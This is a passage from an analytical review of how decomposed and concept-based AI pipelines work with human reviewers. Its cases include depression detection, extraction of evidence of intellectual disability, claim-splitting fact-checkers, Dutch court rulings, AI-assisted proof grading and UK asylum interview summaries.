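BERT did much better on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data, where even a method that counted phrases beat it on average. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. For example, in one dataset, the depressed users came from a depression forum and the other users from a general question forum, so a model could learn to recognise the forum's usual topics. For one depressed user, the posts that most influenced BERT were about loneliness and life after college, while the posts that most influenced the symptom model described low self-esteem and suicidal thoughts.

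The averages overstate how widely the symptom scores help. Most of their advantage comes from models trained on that forum-based dataset, for which BERT's F1 on the other two datasets was 0.15 and 0.22. In the remaining four transfers, the average F1 was 0.44 for BERT and 0.46 for the symptom scores.

The F1 of 0.15 is also misleading, because BERT ranked depressed users above others almost as well as the symptom model did on the same test. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random depressed user gets a higher score than a random other user, was 0.84 for BERT and 0.85 for the symptom model. BERT's main problem was its threshold, which a clinic could correct with some labelled local cases. On another transfer from the forum-based dataset, BERT's ranking was worse than the symptom model's, at 0.66 compared with 0.78.

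The symptom model is still the better choice for a new clinic, because developers rarely know in advance which shortcuts a dataset contains. Koh and colleagues found a similar benefit when classifying bird species. When they changed which backgrounds went with which species, the end-to-end model was wrong 63% of the time and the concept models were wrong 48% to 50% of the time. In both studies, people also told the model what to look for, so splitting the task did not produce the benefit on its own.

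Nguyen and colleagues tested the symptom detectors on 900 hand-labelled posts. F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. Typical errors involved sentences such as one about losing interest in a particular man. Clinicians could correct such errors, but the study didn't test this, and the models read up to 400 posts per user, which produces up to 3,600 symptom scores. The "depressed" users had identified themselves through their posts or choice of forum, so the results provide little evidence of accuracy against a clinical diagnosis.

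### When a concept carries more than its name

A person who corrects a concept assumes that its score reflects only the named concept. Suppose a model gives "sleep problems" a score of 0.9 for depressed users who sleep badly and 0.7 for other users who sleep badly. Both scores round to "present", so the concept looks accurate, but f can use the difference to separate the two groups, which researchers call leakage.

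It undermines both uses of the concepts. A clinician who sees "sleep problems: present" doesn't see the real reason for the verdict. If she confirms the symptom by raising its score from 0.7 to 1, she pushes the verdict towards depression, even though the model had already recorded it.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of these concepts, so in training the model may encode signs of spread in the score for aggressiveness. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the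 name helps it predict "male".

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: an incomplete list of concepts, too little weight on getting the concepts right, concept scores that can hold too much information, and a final function f that is unsuited to the task. Nguyen and colleagues' longer lists of numbers are an example of scores that can hold too much information. These lists raised F1 on familiar data from 0.55 to 0.60, presumably by passing on information that the nine scores don't contain.

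Sun and colleagues' adjustment step is also a likely source. It uses the correct verdict to set the training scores, giving zero to every concept that belongs to a different class. A negative review that praises the food therefore scores zero for "amazing flavours", so the model learns to predict both the verdict and what the review says about flavour. This step accounted for most of the accuracy gain that closed the gap with RoBERTa.

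An experiment by Sun and colleagues fits this reading. When they removed the concept "overpriced", 2,726 negative verdicts became positive. A separate model found a clear complaint about price in 79% of those reviews. In the other 564, either that model missed the complaint or "overpriced" stood for something else. Crowdworkers rated the match between concepts and the texts that activated them most at 4.12 out of 5, but leakage could still affect the weaker activations.

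Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so the usual scores won't reveal it. Parisini and colleagues measure it with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If c is the true concept, ĉ the model's score for it and y the right verdict, then leakage shows up as

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

The model's score for "sleep problems" should not reveal more about depression than sleep problems themselves do. The same comparison measures leakage between concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a related method that compares how well true and learned concepts predict the verdict, starting with the concepts that should be least relevant.

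These estimates can be unstable. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, validated another leakage measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to calculate it. A more direct test is to correct the concepts on labelled cases and see whether the verdicts improve. Both approaches need true concept labels, but many text systems have only labels supplied by a language model.

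### What it costs to stop leakage

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train g and f separately and round every concept to yes or no before f sees it. In the sleep example, both groups would get a 1. According to Parisini and colleagues, such models cannot leak, but they are less accurate when the concepts are incomplete. Koh and colleagues' bird results give a rough idea of how much separate training alone can reduce accuracy, with 24.0% of verdicts wrong instead of 19.9%. On knee X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, the loss of accuracy was very small.

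Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) built a text system that uses a small language model instead of human labels to keep adding important concepts until its list of concepts is complete. But a longer list takes longer to check, and a reviewer can't realistically go through several hundred concepts per case.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is harmless. If a list of concepts is bound to be incomplete, a model can carry the missing information in a separate channel, as long as everything about each named concept stays in that concept's score. The model is then about as accurate as an end-to-end one, and people can still correct the concepts. But they can't see what is in the separate channel, so they no longer see all the reasons for a verdict.

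Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that corrections can still do harm in such a model. The harm from correcting a set of concepts S is

η(S) = average error after correcting S − average error with no corrections

and it can be arbitrarily large even when the model comes as close as anyone likes to meeting the conditions for harmless leakage. For example, the extra channel may have learned to compensate for a concept that the model often gets wrong. When a reviewer corrects the concept, the compensation remains, and a right verdict becomes wrong.

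Training a model to do well when all its concepts are correct helps only if the reviewer corrects all of them, and in practice people correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for any increase in error as corrections accumulate, which substantially reduced the harm without losing accuracy. The penalty applies to average error, so one correction can still make an individual verdict worse. Yes-or-no concepts with separate training are probably safer for high-stakes cases, if the accuracy is good enough.

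### People correcting concepts in emails

Even a model without leakage helps only if people correct the right concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the others identified sparrows in photographs. Each person saw ten items, two of which the model got wrong. The six email concepts included time pressure and a request to reply.

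| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's verdict | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, the model's verdict alone gave most of the benefit. On the emails the model got wrong, people judged 68% correctly when they also saw the concepts, compared with 55% when they saw only the verdict. This is some of the clearest evidence that readable steps help people catch errors, although it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The effect on overall accuracy was small because the model was wrong about only a fifth of the emails.

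Being able to change the concepts did not help with emails. Of the participants, 36% never changed one. Accuracy was 82% on emails where people made a change and 83% where they didn't. For sparrows, accuracy was 88% with a change and 79% without. People who never made changes may have been less motivated, but excluding them improved the results only for sparrows.

The difference probably arises because it is easier to see whether a bird has a striped chest than to decide whether an email applies time pressure. People changed 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the right ones, compared with 33% and 5% for sparrows. By the reviewer formula in the section on errors and costs, changes at these rates make the concepts more accurate only if fewer than 71% of the email concepts, or 87% of the sparrow concepts, were right to begin with. These limits are rough because some people may have changed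 concepts just to see what would happen.

Depression symptoms are more like the email concepts than like a striped chest. The people who labelled posts for Nguyen and colleagues agreed well but not perfectly on most symptoms, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.91. Clinicians might correct symptoms more accurately than the online volunteers corrected the email concepts, but Bogani and colleagues tested only lay people. The two earlier studies that Bogani and colleagues single out for measuring performance used games and, in one case, skin images.

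### Extracting evidence of intellectual disability

In a simpler design, the model finds the evidence and a person makes the decision. Edwards, Pardiñas and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries* to find people with severe mental illness who probably also had an intellectual disability. They wanted to identify these patients for genetic research, but the summaries often mention only an IQ score or attendance at a special school.

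They tested Flan-T5 and LLaMA 2, which is about six times as large, on 314 summaries. An expert had read each summary in full and found evidence of a disability in 29 of them. Each model first copied out the relevant words, such as "IQ of 65", or reported no evidence. Then either the same model or a person classified the patient from that extract alone. RECTIFIER, by contrast, retrieves whole passages from patient notes. The table gives the best F1 for each arrangement.

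| What happens | Flan-T5 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the full summary | 0.769 | 0.212 |
| Model classifies the extract | 0.863 | 0.449 |
| Person classifies the extract | 0.867 | 0.707 |

The person made a large difference with LLaMA 2 but almost none with Flan-T5, where the difference of 0.004 is smaller than the change from finding one more patient. For LLaMA 2, the paper's table shows a gain of 0.258, but its text reports 0.436. With the prompt that led to the best human result, LLaMA 2 found 86% of the patients from its extracts, but only about a fifth of those it flagged had a disability. The person raised that share to 79% but found only 64% of the patients.

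Extraction also improved Flan-T5's own answers, but only when the prompt contained both a definition of intellectual disability and worked examples. With the other three extraction prompts, Flan-T5 did worse than on the full summaries. The researchers picked the best prompt using the same 314 patients, so the scores are probably a little high.

The average summary was 190 tokens long and the average Flan-T5 extract was 3, partly because most patients had no disability and a good extract for them is just a statement that there is no evidence. Reading all the summaries took about ten hours, while working from extracts took about 20 minutes, or four seconds per patient. Searching the summaries for "IQ" and "mental handicap" took two hours and had an F1 of 0.845, almost as good as the best pipeline, so the pipeline's main advantage over the search was speed.

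### What a reviewer cannot see in an extract

The person working from Flan-T5's best extracts made no false positives but missed 7 of the 29 patients. If the model extracts no evidence, the reviewer has no reason to open the summary. Reviewing more carefully would not help, because the missing evidence is in the roughly 187 tokens that the reviewer never reads. This may be why the person and the model did equally well.

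Extracts can also mislead reviewers, who can't tell invented evidence from real evidence if they see only the extract. With a prompt that contained the definition but no examples, the reviewer's F1 fell to 0.317. Edwards and colleagues report a precision of 0.896 and a recall of 0.193, but their accuracy figure fits only if those two numbers were swapped. In that case, the reviewer found 26 of the 29 patients and wrongly flagged about 109 others. This may be because the model repeated signs listed in the definition, such as premature birth and late talking, as if they were in the summary.

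Even an accurate extract may lack context. "Attended special school" doesn't show whether the reason was a learning difficulty or deafness, and a low IQ score means less if the patient took the test during a psychotic episode. The content moderators who saw highlighted words still read the whole post, which limited the time they saved. Reading only the extracts saves much more time here, but it leaves out the text that would expose such mistakes.

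The full reading that served as the reference standard had errors too. Edwards and colleagues compared the two methods on 547 patients with schizophrenia. Reading in full identified 18 people with a disability and reading extracts identified 14, with 11 on both lists. When the researchers looked again at the ten disputed cases, they found:

| | Clear evidence | Ambiguous evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
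| Only the full reading said "disability" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the extract reading said "disability" | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The expert wrongly flagged at least three patients and missed one, perhaps because it is hard to stay attentive through ten hours of summaries. Reading extracts missed two clear cases but may have avoided some of the expert's mistakes.

The researchers also checked the classifications against genetic data. New mutations in genes linked to developmental disorders were more common among patients classified as disabled, whichever method had classified them. The odds ratio was 29.1 for the person working from extracts, 21.1 for full reading and 15.7 for the model alone. These ratios support the claim that all three methods found a real group of patients, but they depend on three or four patients' mutations in each group, and their confidence intervals overlap too much to show which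 method was best.

Missing a quarter of the patients may be acceptable in genetic research if those found are correct, but it would be much harder to accept if the classification decided who received support. A clinic could reduce the risk with little effort by highlighting each extract in the full summary, so that the reviewer can check its context and confirm that the words are there. To catch omissions, it could run the keyword search on every summary for which the model reports no evidence and have someone read the matching summaries in full. Reading a random sample of the summaries that the reviewer had passed would show how many patients remain undetected, although reading 100 would take over three hours and find only two or three such patients.

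## Fact-checking, court rulings and proof grading

The reviewer who worked from extracts could not recover evidence that the model had left out. Automatic fact-checking carries a similar risk, because many systems split a text into short statements and check each one without the rest of the text. Studies comparing this method with checking the whole text have found small or mixed gains. Recent studies of court rulings and mathematical proofs had similar results.

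### Cutting a text into claims

Long answers from language models often mix true and false statements, sometimes within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, therefore proposed scoring an answer by its atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each convey one piece of information:

score = atomic facts that a chosen source supports / all atomic facts in the answer

A model's FActScore is the percentage of facts in an answer that are supported by a source, averaged over the questions the model answers. To measure it, researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT drafted a list of the atomic facts in each biography, annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. This stage review cost $4 per biography because each contained 26 to 41 facts on average. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which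 could search the web, scored 72%.

The researchers then automated the process and found that the most accurate judge of single facts did not always give the most accurate overall score. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a small LLaMA model did, but most of its mistakes were in the same direction, so it overrated two of the three systems. The LLaMA model, combined with a second check, made mistakes that largely cancelled out. That is good enough for ranking systems, but not for a verdict on one text, where the errors don't cancel.

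The score also weights all facts equally and doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. In one example, a biography of Mary I of England scores well without explaining how she became queen. Min and colleagues warn against using the score for debatable claims, and say it may not suit human writing that is meant to deceive.

### When splitting helps a fact-checker

A system that checks claims separately has to combine its answers into a verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a test in which a claim passed only if the source document supported every atomic fact in it. Splitting claims into atomic facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, but it multiplied time and cost by two to four.

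In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) studied when splitting a text helps. In their pipeline, a model splits the text into claims, a search finds evidence for each claim, and a checker scores each claim from 0 to 1. The text counts as supported if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5. The table compares two ways of splitting the text with checking it whole. The measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 50%.

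| Text | Checker | Uncut | Verifiable claims only | Every atomic fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims (34 tokens) | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims (34 tokens) | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers (67 tokens) | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers (67 tokens) | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |
| Bing Chat answers (352 tokens) | MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.7% |
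| Bing Chat answers (352 tokens) | GPT-4o mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 49.6% |

Splitting helped most when the checker was weak or the text was long. On short Wikipedia claims, it cost MiniCheck 5 to 9 points.

The study's F1 scores make some of the gains look much larger. On the ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck's F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when it checked only the verifiable claims. But it had mostly become more likely to accept any answer, supported or not. Its acceptance rate rose from 38% to 77% for supported answers and from 25% to 59% for unsupported ones. Accepting every answer would have given an F1 of 0.70.

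A likely reason for the leniency is how MiniCheck uses evidence. It compares a text with each search result separately and keeps the best score, so a single web page has to support the whole answer if it isn't split. Once the answer is split into claims, a different page can support each one. RECTIFIER, the patient screening pipeline, probably also gained more from separate searches than from separate questions.

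GPT-4o mini, which reads the search results together, became stricter instead. When it checked every atomic fact, the share of supported ChatGPT answers it accepted fell from 79% to 47%. The harmonic mean may explain this. If eight of an answer's nine claims score 1 and the ninth scores 0.2, the mean is 9/(8 + 5) ≈ 0.69 and the answer passes. If the ninth scores 0.01, the mean is 9/(8 + 100) ≈ 0.08 and the answer fails. A checker that gives extreme scores can therefore reject a supported answer by misjudging one claim, and errors compound almost as they do when a patient must meet every criterion.

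Hu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, where kₒ is the complexity of the original and k_d that of the pieces. Let e be the error from searching once for the whole text, and E the combined error from cutting it and searching for every piece. Splitting helps when

A(k_d)(1 − E) > A(kₒ)(1 − e)

If e is 5%, a weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on pieces benefits even if E is 28%. A strong checker that improves from 90% to 95% benefits only if E is below 10%. The researchers did not measure E, but they tested the idea by joining one to nine statements from Bing Chat answers and having GPT-4o cut each text into a set number of claims. For single statements, F1 fell from 0.94 uncut to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of nine statements, it rose from 0.62 uncut to 0.73 with six claims,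 then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

### How cutting changes the meaning

The researchers also read cases in which the checker was right about the uncut text but wrong after the split. They found four kinds of error:

- **Omission:** a central claim or a logical link disappears. One text said that France cancelled visas because of a Pakistani politician's criticism, and the pieces kept the cancellations but not the reason.
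- **Ambiguity:** a piece refers to "the bacterium" without saying which one.
- **Over-splitting:** the pieces repeat one another or state trivial facts.
- **Alteration:** a piece says something the text did not. One text credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank, and the pieces stated that they had not founded it. A checker would confirm those pieces and pass a false text.

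One of their examples of omission is a sentence claiming that other countries have proved the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID drug. The split produced three claims:

| Claim after the split | What a checker would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| Other countries have proved something | Supported, because it is too vague to be false |
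| The FDA withdrew approval of hydroxychloroquine | Supported, because the agency ended its emergency authorisation in 2020 |
| Hydroxychloroquine was considered a COVID drug | Supported |

All three claims pass, so the sentence passes, but nobody has checked whether other countries proved the FDA wrong. This mistake would happen even with a perfect checker. It would be better to keep "other countries have proved that the FDA was wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine" as one claim, since its parts mean little separately.

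Reviewing the atomic facts after splitting can recover lost accuracy. When GPT-4o reviewed and rewrote the atomic facts from the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit text. The instructions allowed GPT-4o to leave a text whole, so some of this gain may come from splitting less.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the original text supported only 86% of the pieces one method produced, and recommends discarding any unsupported piece. This filter would remove the denials about the World Bank but could not restore the missing claim about the FDA.

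### Matching the evidence to the claim

Later work has tried to split claims into pieces that suit the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers do not always perform best on the smallest pieces, and trains a small model to choose how finely to split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also improves the splitting step but finds that search and checking errors still limit the result. Its system sometimes left a compound statement whole and accepted it on evidence for only part of it, so splitting too little can also cause errors.

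*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each claim needs its own evidence. The researchers split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims. Annotators labelled each claim true, false or unverified, and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whole rumours with different kinds of help.

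| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Claims with Qwen's labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Claims with Qwen's labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

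With correct labels, splitting produced a statistically significant gain only when each claim had its own evidence. People supplied both the labels and the evidence, so the score of 0.627 is an upper limit for an automatic system. With Qwen's own labels, splitting gained 0.03 over checking the whole rumour, which is less than the typical variation between runs. These results also seem to come from a smaller test set. On MMM-Fact, which has neither labels nor separate evidence for individual claims, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

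The kind of labelling error also mattered. A second model was much worse than Qwen at labelling claims (F1 of 0.46 versus 0.57), but its labels led to almost the same accuracy on whole rumours when each claim had its own evidence. It labelled 35% of claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. Akhter and colleagues conclude that an "unverified" label does less harm than a confident wrong one. This evidence is weak because the second model's results varied widely between runs and it recognised only 4% of the false claims.

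An "unverified" label could also show a journalist where to look. The researchers leave open whether lists of claims help human fact-checkers find missing evidence or just give them more to read.

Splitting an answer into claims works better for finding false statements than for finding omissions. Besides the incomplete answers discussed earlier, Zhang tested questions about common misconceptions, where checking an answer claim by claim was competitive with judging it whole, and significantly better for two of the models.

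### Sorting the sentences of Dutch court rulings

Legal search and summary tools must distinguish sentences in a ruling that state facts, report a party's arguments, give the court's reasoning or announce its decision. Many sentences do none of these. In *It Depends on the Task*, Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck (2026) built a dataset of 8,391 sentences from 100 Dutch rulings, with labels from two legal experts, and compared a single five-way classifier with two pipelines.

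Both pipelines start with a filter that estimates whether a sentence has any of the four roles. In one, a single classifier then chooses among the roles. In the other, four separate detectors each look for one role. The filter does not discard anything outright. Instead, the pipeline multiplies the probabilities:

P(role) = P(relevant) × P(role, if relevant)

The researchers also tested a version of each system that used the heading above a sentence, because a section headed "Facts" contains more facts than other sections. The table shows macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, on 1,502 test sentences. All the systems use RobBERT, a Dutch language model.

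| System | Without headings | With headings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct five-way classifier | 0.668 | 0.677 |
| Filter, then one role classifier | 0.651 | 0.661 |
| Filter, then four detectors | 0.660 | 0.681 |
| Role classifier alone, on correctly filtered sentences | 0.753 | 0.769 |

The better pipeline leads the direct classifier by 0.004 in macro F1, and only when both use headings. The lead depends on one rare label, for sentences that announce a decision. The pipeline found 58 of these 69 sentences and the direct classifier found 49, and macro F1 gives this label as much weight as far more common ones. The direct classifier labelled more sentences correctly overall, 67.6% compared with 65.5%.

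The last row shows that testing a stage alone can overstate how well it works in the pipeline. The role classifier scores higher alone partly because it chooses from four labels instead of five. But even on those same four labels, with headings, its average F1 drops from 0.77 alone to 0.66 in the pipeline.

The filter causes the drop. It recognises 89% of the relevant sentences but only 61% of the irrelevant ones. If it were used as a strict yes-or-no filter, it would discard 110 relevant sentences and pass on 212 irrelevant ones, which would make up a fifth of the next stage's input. The role classifier has no label for irrelevant sentences and was trained only on relevant ones, so it assigns a role to every irrelevant sentence it receives. Judging relevance in a separate step did not make it easier. The direct classifier also has difficulty with it, and about 60% of the errors in all three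 systems are about relevance.

Sheth and colleagues do not think the gain justifies the extra complexity. They value the stages because users can measure each one and choose which errors to accept. A tool that finds relevant statutes from the facts of a case needs high precision, because a stray sentence of the court's reasoning could reveal which statutes apply. The separate fact detector suits this use, with a precision of 89%, although it finds only 58% of the facts. A summary should miss as few facts as possible, so the role classifier suits it better, finding 68% of them at a precision of 80%.

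These figures again assume perfect filtering. The full pipeline, with four detectors, has 65% precision and 57% recall on facts. The researchers did not test any of their recommendations in a working search or summary tool.

Their claim that the direct classifier offers only one trade-off seems too strong. The classifier also produces a probability for every label, so a user could set a higher threshold for facts. They tried one set of thresholds, which lowered the classifier's F1 to 0.624, but they chose those thresholds to maximise each label's F1 rather than to favour precision or recall.

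Being able to replace one stage is a clearer advantage. A court could have a person filter the sentences and keep the role classifier, which would then score about as well as it does when tested on its own. But that person would have to read every sentence, and might find it almost as easy to assign the roles too.

### Grading proofs and code

The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, invited people to use AI to prove ten statements in number theory. Its organisers received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs and over a million lines of code. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe a pipeline that helps graders assess them:

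1. A script runs or builds the code and records whether it works and what it produces.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems, without seeing the code.
3. Another agent does the same for the code, using the script's results but not the written proof.
4. A further agent compares the summaries and reports where they conflict.
5. The grader rates the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

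Separating the proof and code in the middle steps prevents one agent from assuming that the text is right about what the code proves. The grader can still open the full submission, so a poor summary doesn't remove any evidence.

Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, graded 137 submissions with and without the summaries. The table combines the models' verdicts and compares them with human experts' verdicts. "Wrongly rated correct" is shown as a share of all verdicts.

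| | Code, no summaries | Code, with summaries | Proofs, no summaries | Proofs, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 54.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Wrongly rated correct | 23.6% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Too lenient | 37.5% | 25.8% | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Too strict | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% | 18.0% |

All three models improved on code, but their starting point was low, since rating every piece "partial" would also have agreed with the experts 54.2% of the time. The greatest benefit was that the models wrongly rated code correct half as often.

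On written proofs, the summaries made the models stricter but didn't improve their judgement overall. They prevented about 9 wrong ratings of "correct" but caused about 12 more proofs that were correct to receive a lower grade. That could be worthwhile for a journal concerned about publishing a false proof.

### Why the budgets had to match

The pipeline makes three extra model calls before the grader starts, so the improvement on code could have come from the extra computation alone, the problem that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined. Sorani and colleagues therefore set a spending limit for each verdict and deducted the cost of the summaries from it. With a $1.25 limit and $0.80 spent on summaries, for example, a grader with summaries could spend another $0.45, and one without them the full $1.25.

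This makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a larger budget. Spending may still differ, because a grader without summaries may stop well before it reaches the limit. The fairest comparison would have that grader use the remaining money to review its verdict or grade the submission again.

It is also unclear from the budget which part of the pipeline helped, and the researchers did not test the parts separately. Running the code gives the grader facts that are hard to establish by reading it. The agent that summarises the code also receives a warning that code can run without errors and still verify less than the submission claims. The prompt for grading without summaries is much shorter and has no such warning, so adding one there might produce some of the same improvement.

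A written proof cannot be checked by running it. Whether a gap matters depends on the rest of the argument, and a list of problems in under 250 words may make a minor gap look serious. This would explain why the graders became stricter without becoming more accurate, although the study did not test this explanation.

The reference standard may also favour the pipeline. A single expert judged each part of a submission, and the experts read similar AI summaries from other models before grading the written proofs and most of the code. They also read the work in full, but the summaries could have drawn their attention to the same problems. The study therefore does not measure whether the summaries made the experts faster or more accurate.

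### What each part needs from the whole

These results suggest splitting a text only where someone can judge a part without the rest. This is usually possible for a date in a biography or for whether a program runs. It is possible for a causal claim only if the cause and effect stay together. A step in a proof often can't be judged alone, because a later step may fill a gap in it. A reader may also need the surrounding text to tell whether a sentence in a ruling states a fact or repeats a party's version of events. All the Dutch systems, including the direct classifier, lacked that context because they read one sentence at a time, with at most its heading.

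It also matters whether an early step can lose information that a later step needs. A fact-checker that sees only the pieces of a text cannot recover a claim missing from them, whereas the proof graders could return to the full submission. Giving later steps the original text helps when missing information is the problem, but it does not solve everything, as Akhter and colleagues found when they repeated all the evidence for every claim.

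Bu and colleagues tested two remedies for information loss in their mathematics pipelines. In one pipeline, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points of accuracy when later steps could not see the original problem. The loss fell to 7.0 points when the step that listed the problem's quantities was told to keep the relationships between them as well. In another pipeline, one step condensed the problem. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points when the next step saw the original, but fell by 2.5 points when the condensing step saw it instead, so the original is most useful immediately after the step that loses information.

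## Asylum decisions in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews but requires the official who decides the claim to read the full transcript too. How well this protects claimants depends on how carefully officials read the transcript after seeing the summary.

### How an official decides a claim

An official interviews the claimant, usually for about two hours, and produces a transcript that can run to more than 50 pages. The decision also draws on the claimant's documents and on the Home Office's notes about conditions in the country concerned. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the digital rights organisation commissioned from lawyers, sets out the two stages that the law requires:

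1. On the balance of probabilities, does the claimant have a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would cause them to fear persecution, and do they fear it?
2. Is there a reasonable likelihood that they would face persecution if they returned, without protection from it?

These questions resemble the criteria in a decomposed pipeline, but officials can't answer them from a fixed checklist. The Court of Appeal has held that "everything capable of having a bearing" on a claim must receive its due weight. A remark late in the interview may decide the case, and nobody can list in advance what a summary has to keep.

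Many of these decisions are poor even without AI. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that internal checkers rated 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory in the year to October 2025, and another 6% probably wrong or seriously deficient on matters such as safeguarding. In a survey of officials, 84% said that senior managers put quantity ahead of quality, and those who left the job had typically stayed about 11 months.

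### The two pilots

The Home Office tested two tools in 2024. One summarises the interview transcript, and the other is a chat-based search tool that finds and summarises country information. Neither recommends a decision, so the official still weighs the evidence and decides.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officials who had each tool with colleagues who did not. The summary pilot ran in two phases.

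| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Officials logged their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices based on availability. The saving also excludes the time of the technical specialists who checked every summary before an official saw it and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete.

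Only 26 users who received the remaining summaries responded to the survey, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Just 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. For policy search, 79% were confident that the answers matched the country notes, and two people (5%) were not confident in the tool's accuracy.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said the omission reduced the time they saved.

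### Did the tools affect decisions?

The Home Office measured the quality of decisions, but not well enough to rule out harm. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion. The published evaluation does not give the sample size. Even reviewing every case in the summary pilot would have left a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the difference between the groups.

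The reviewers recorded their judgements in Calibre, the Home Office's quality-scoring system, whose figures are in doubt. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions over 12 months were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers rechecked the work of the specialists who assess decisions and rated only 38% of it satisfactory.

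A larger problem is that the specialists removed the faulty summaries before anyone could use them. The pilot therefore tested how officials work with summaries that have passed a check, and could not show how often officials would notice a bad one. The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision. People who rely too much on a tool may not realise it, so these interviews are weak evidence against over-reliance.

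A better test would use closed cases. Researchers could delete an important fact from some summaries, give officials the summaries and full transcripts, and count how many decisions took the missing fact into account.

### Why an omission is hard to catch

Suppose a claimant says early in the interview that he attended protests. On page 38 of the transcript, he adds that the police arrested his brother and then asked for him by name. The summary includes the protests but leaves out the brother. The official then searches the country information for the treatment of protesters but not of detainees' relatives, so the omission affects both the summary and the search.

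If the summary had instead said that the claimant never protested, the official would probably notice the contradiction when reading the transcript. But the summary gives no sign that the brother has been left out. The person who classified patients from short extracts had the same difficulty, but asylum officials have the full text and a duty to read it. Many also remember the interview themselves. In Tuckett's survey, 73% said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim.

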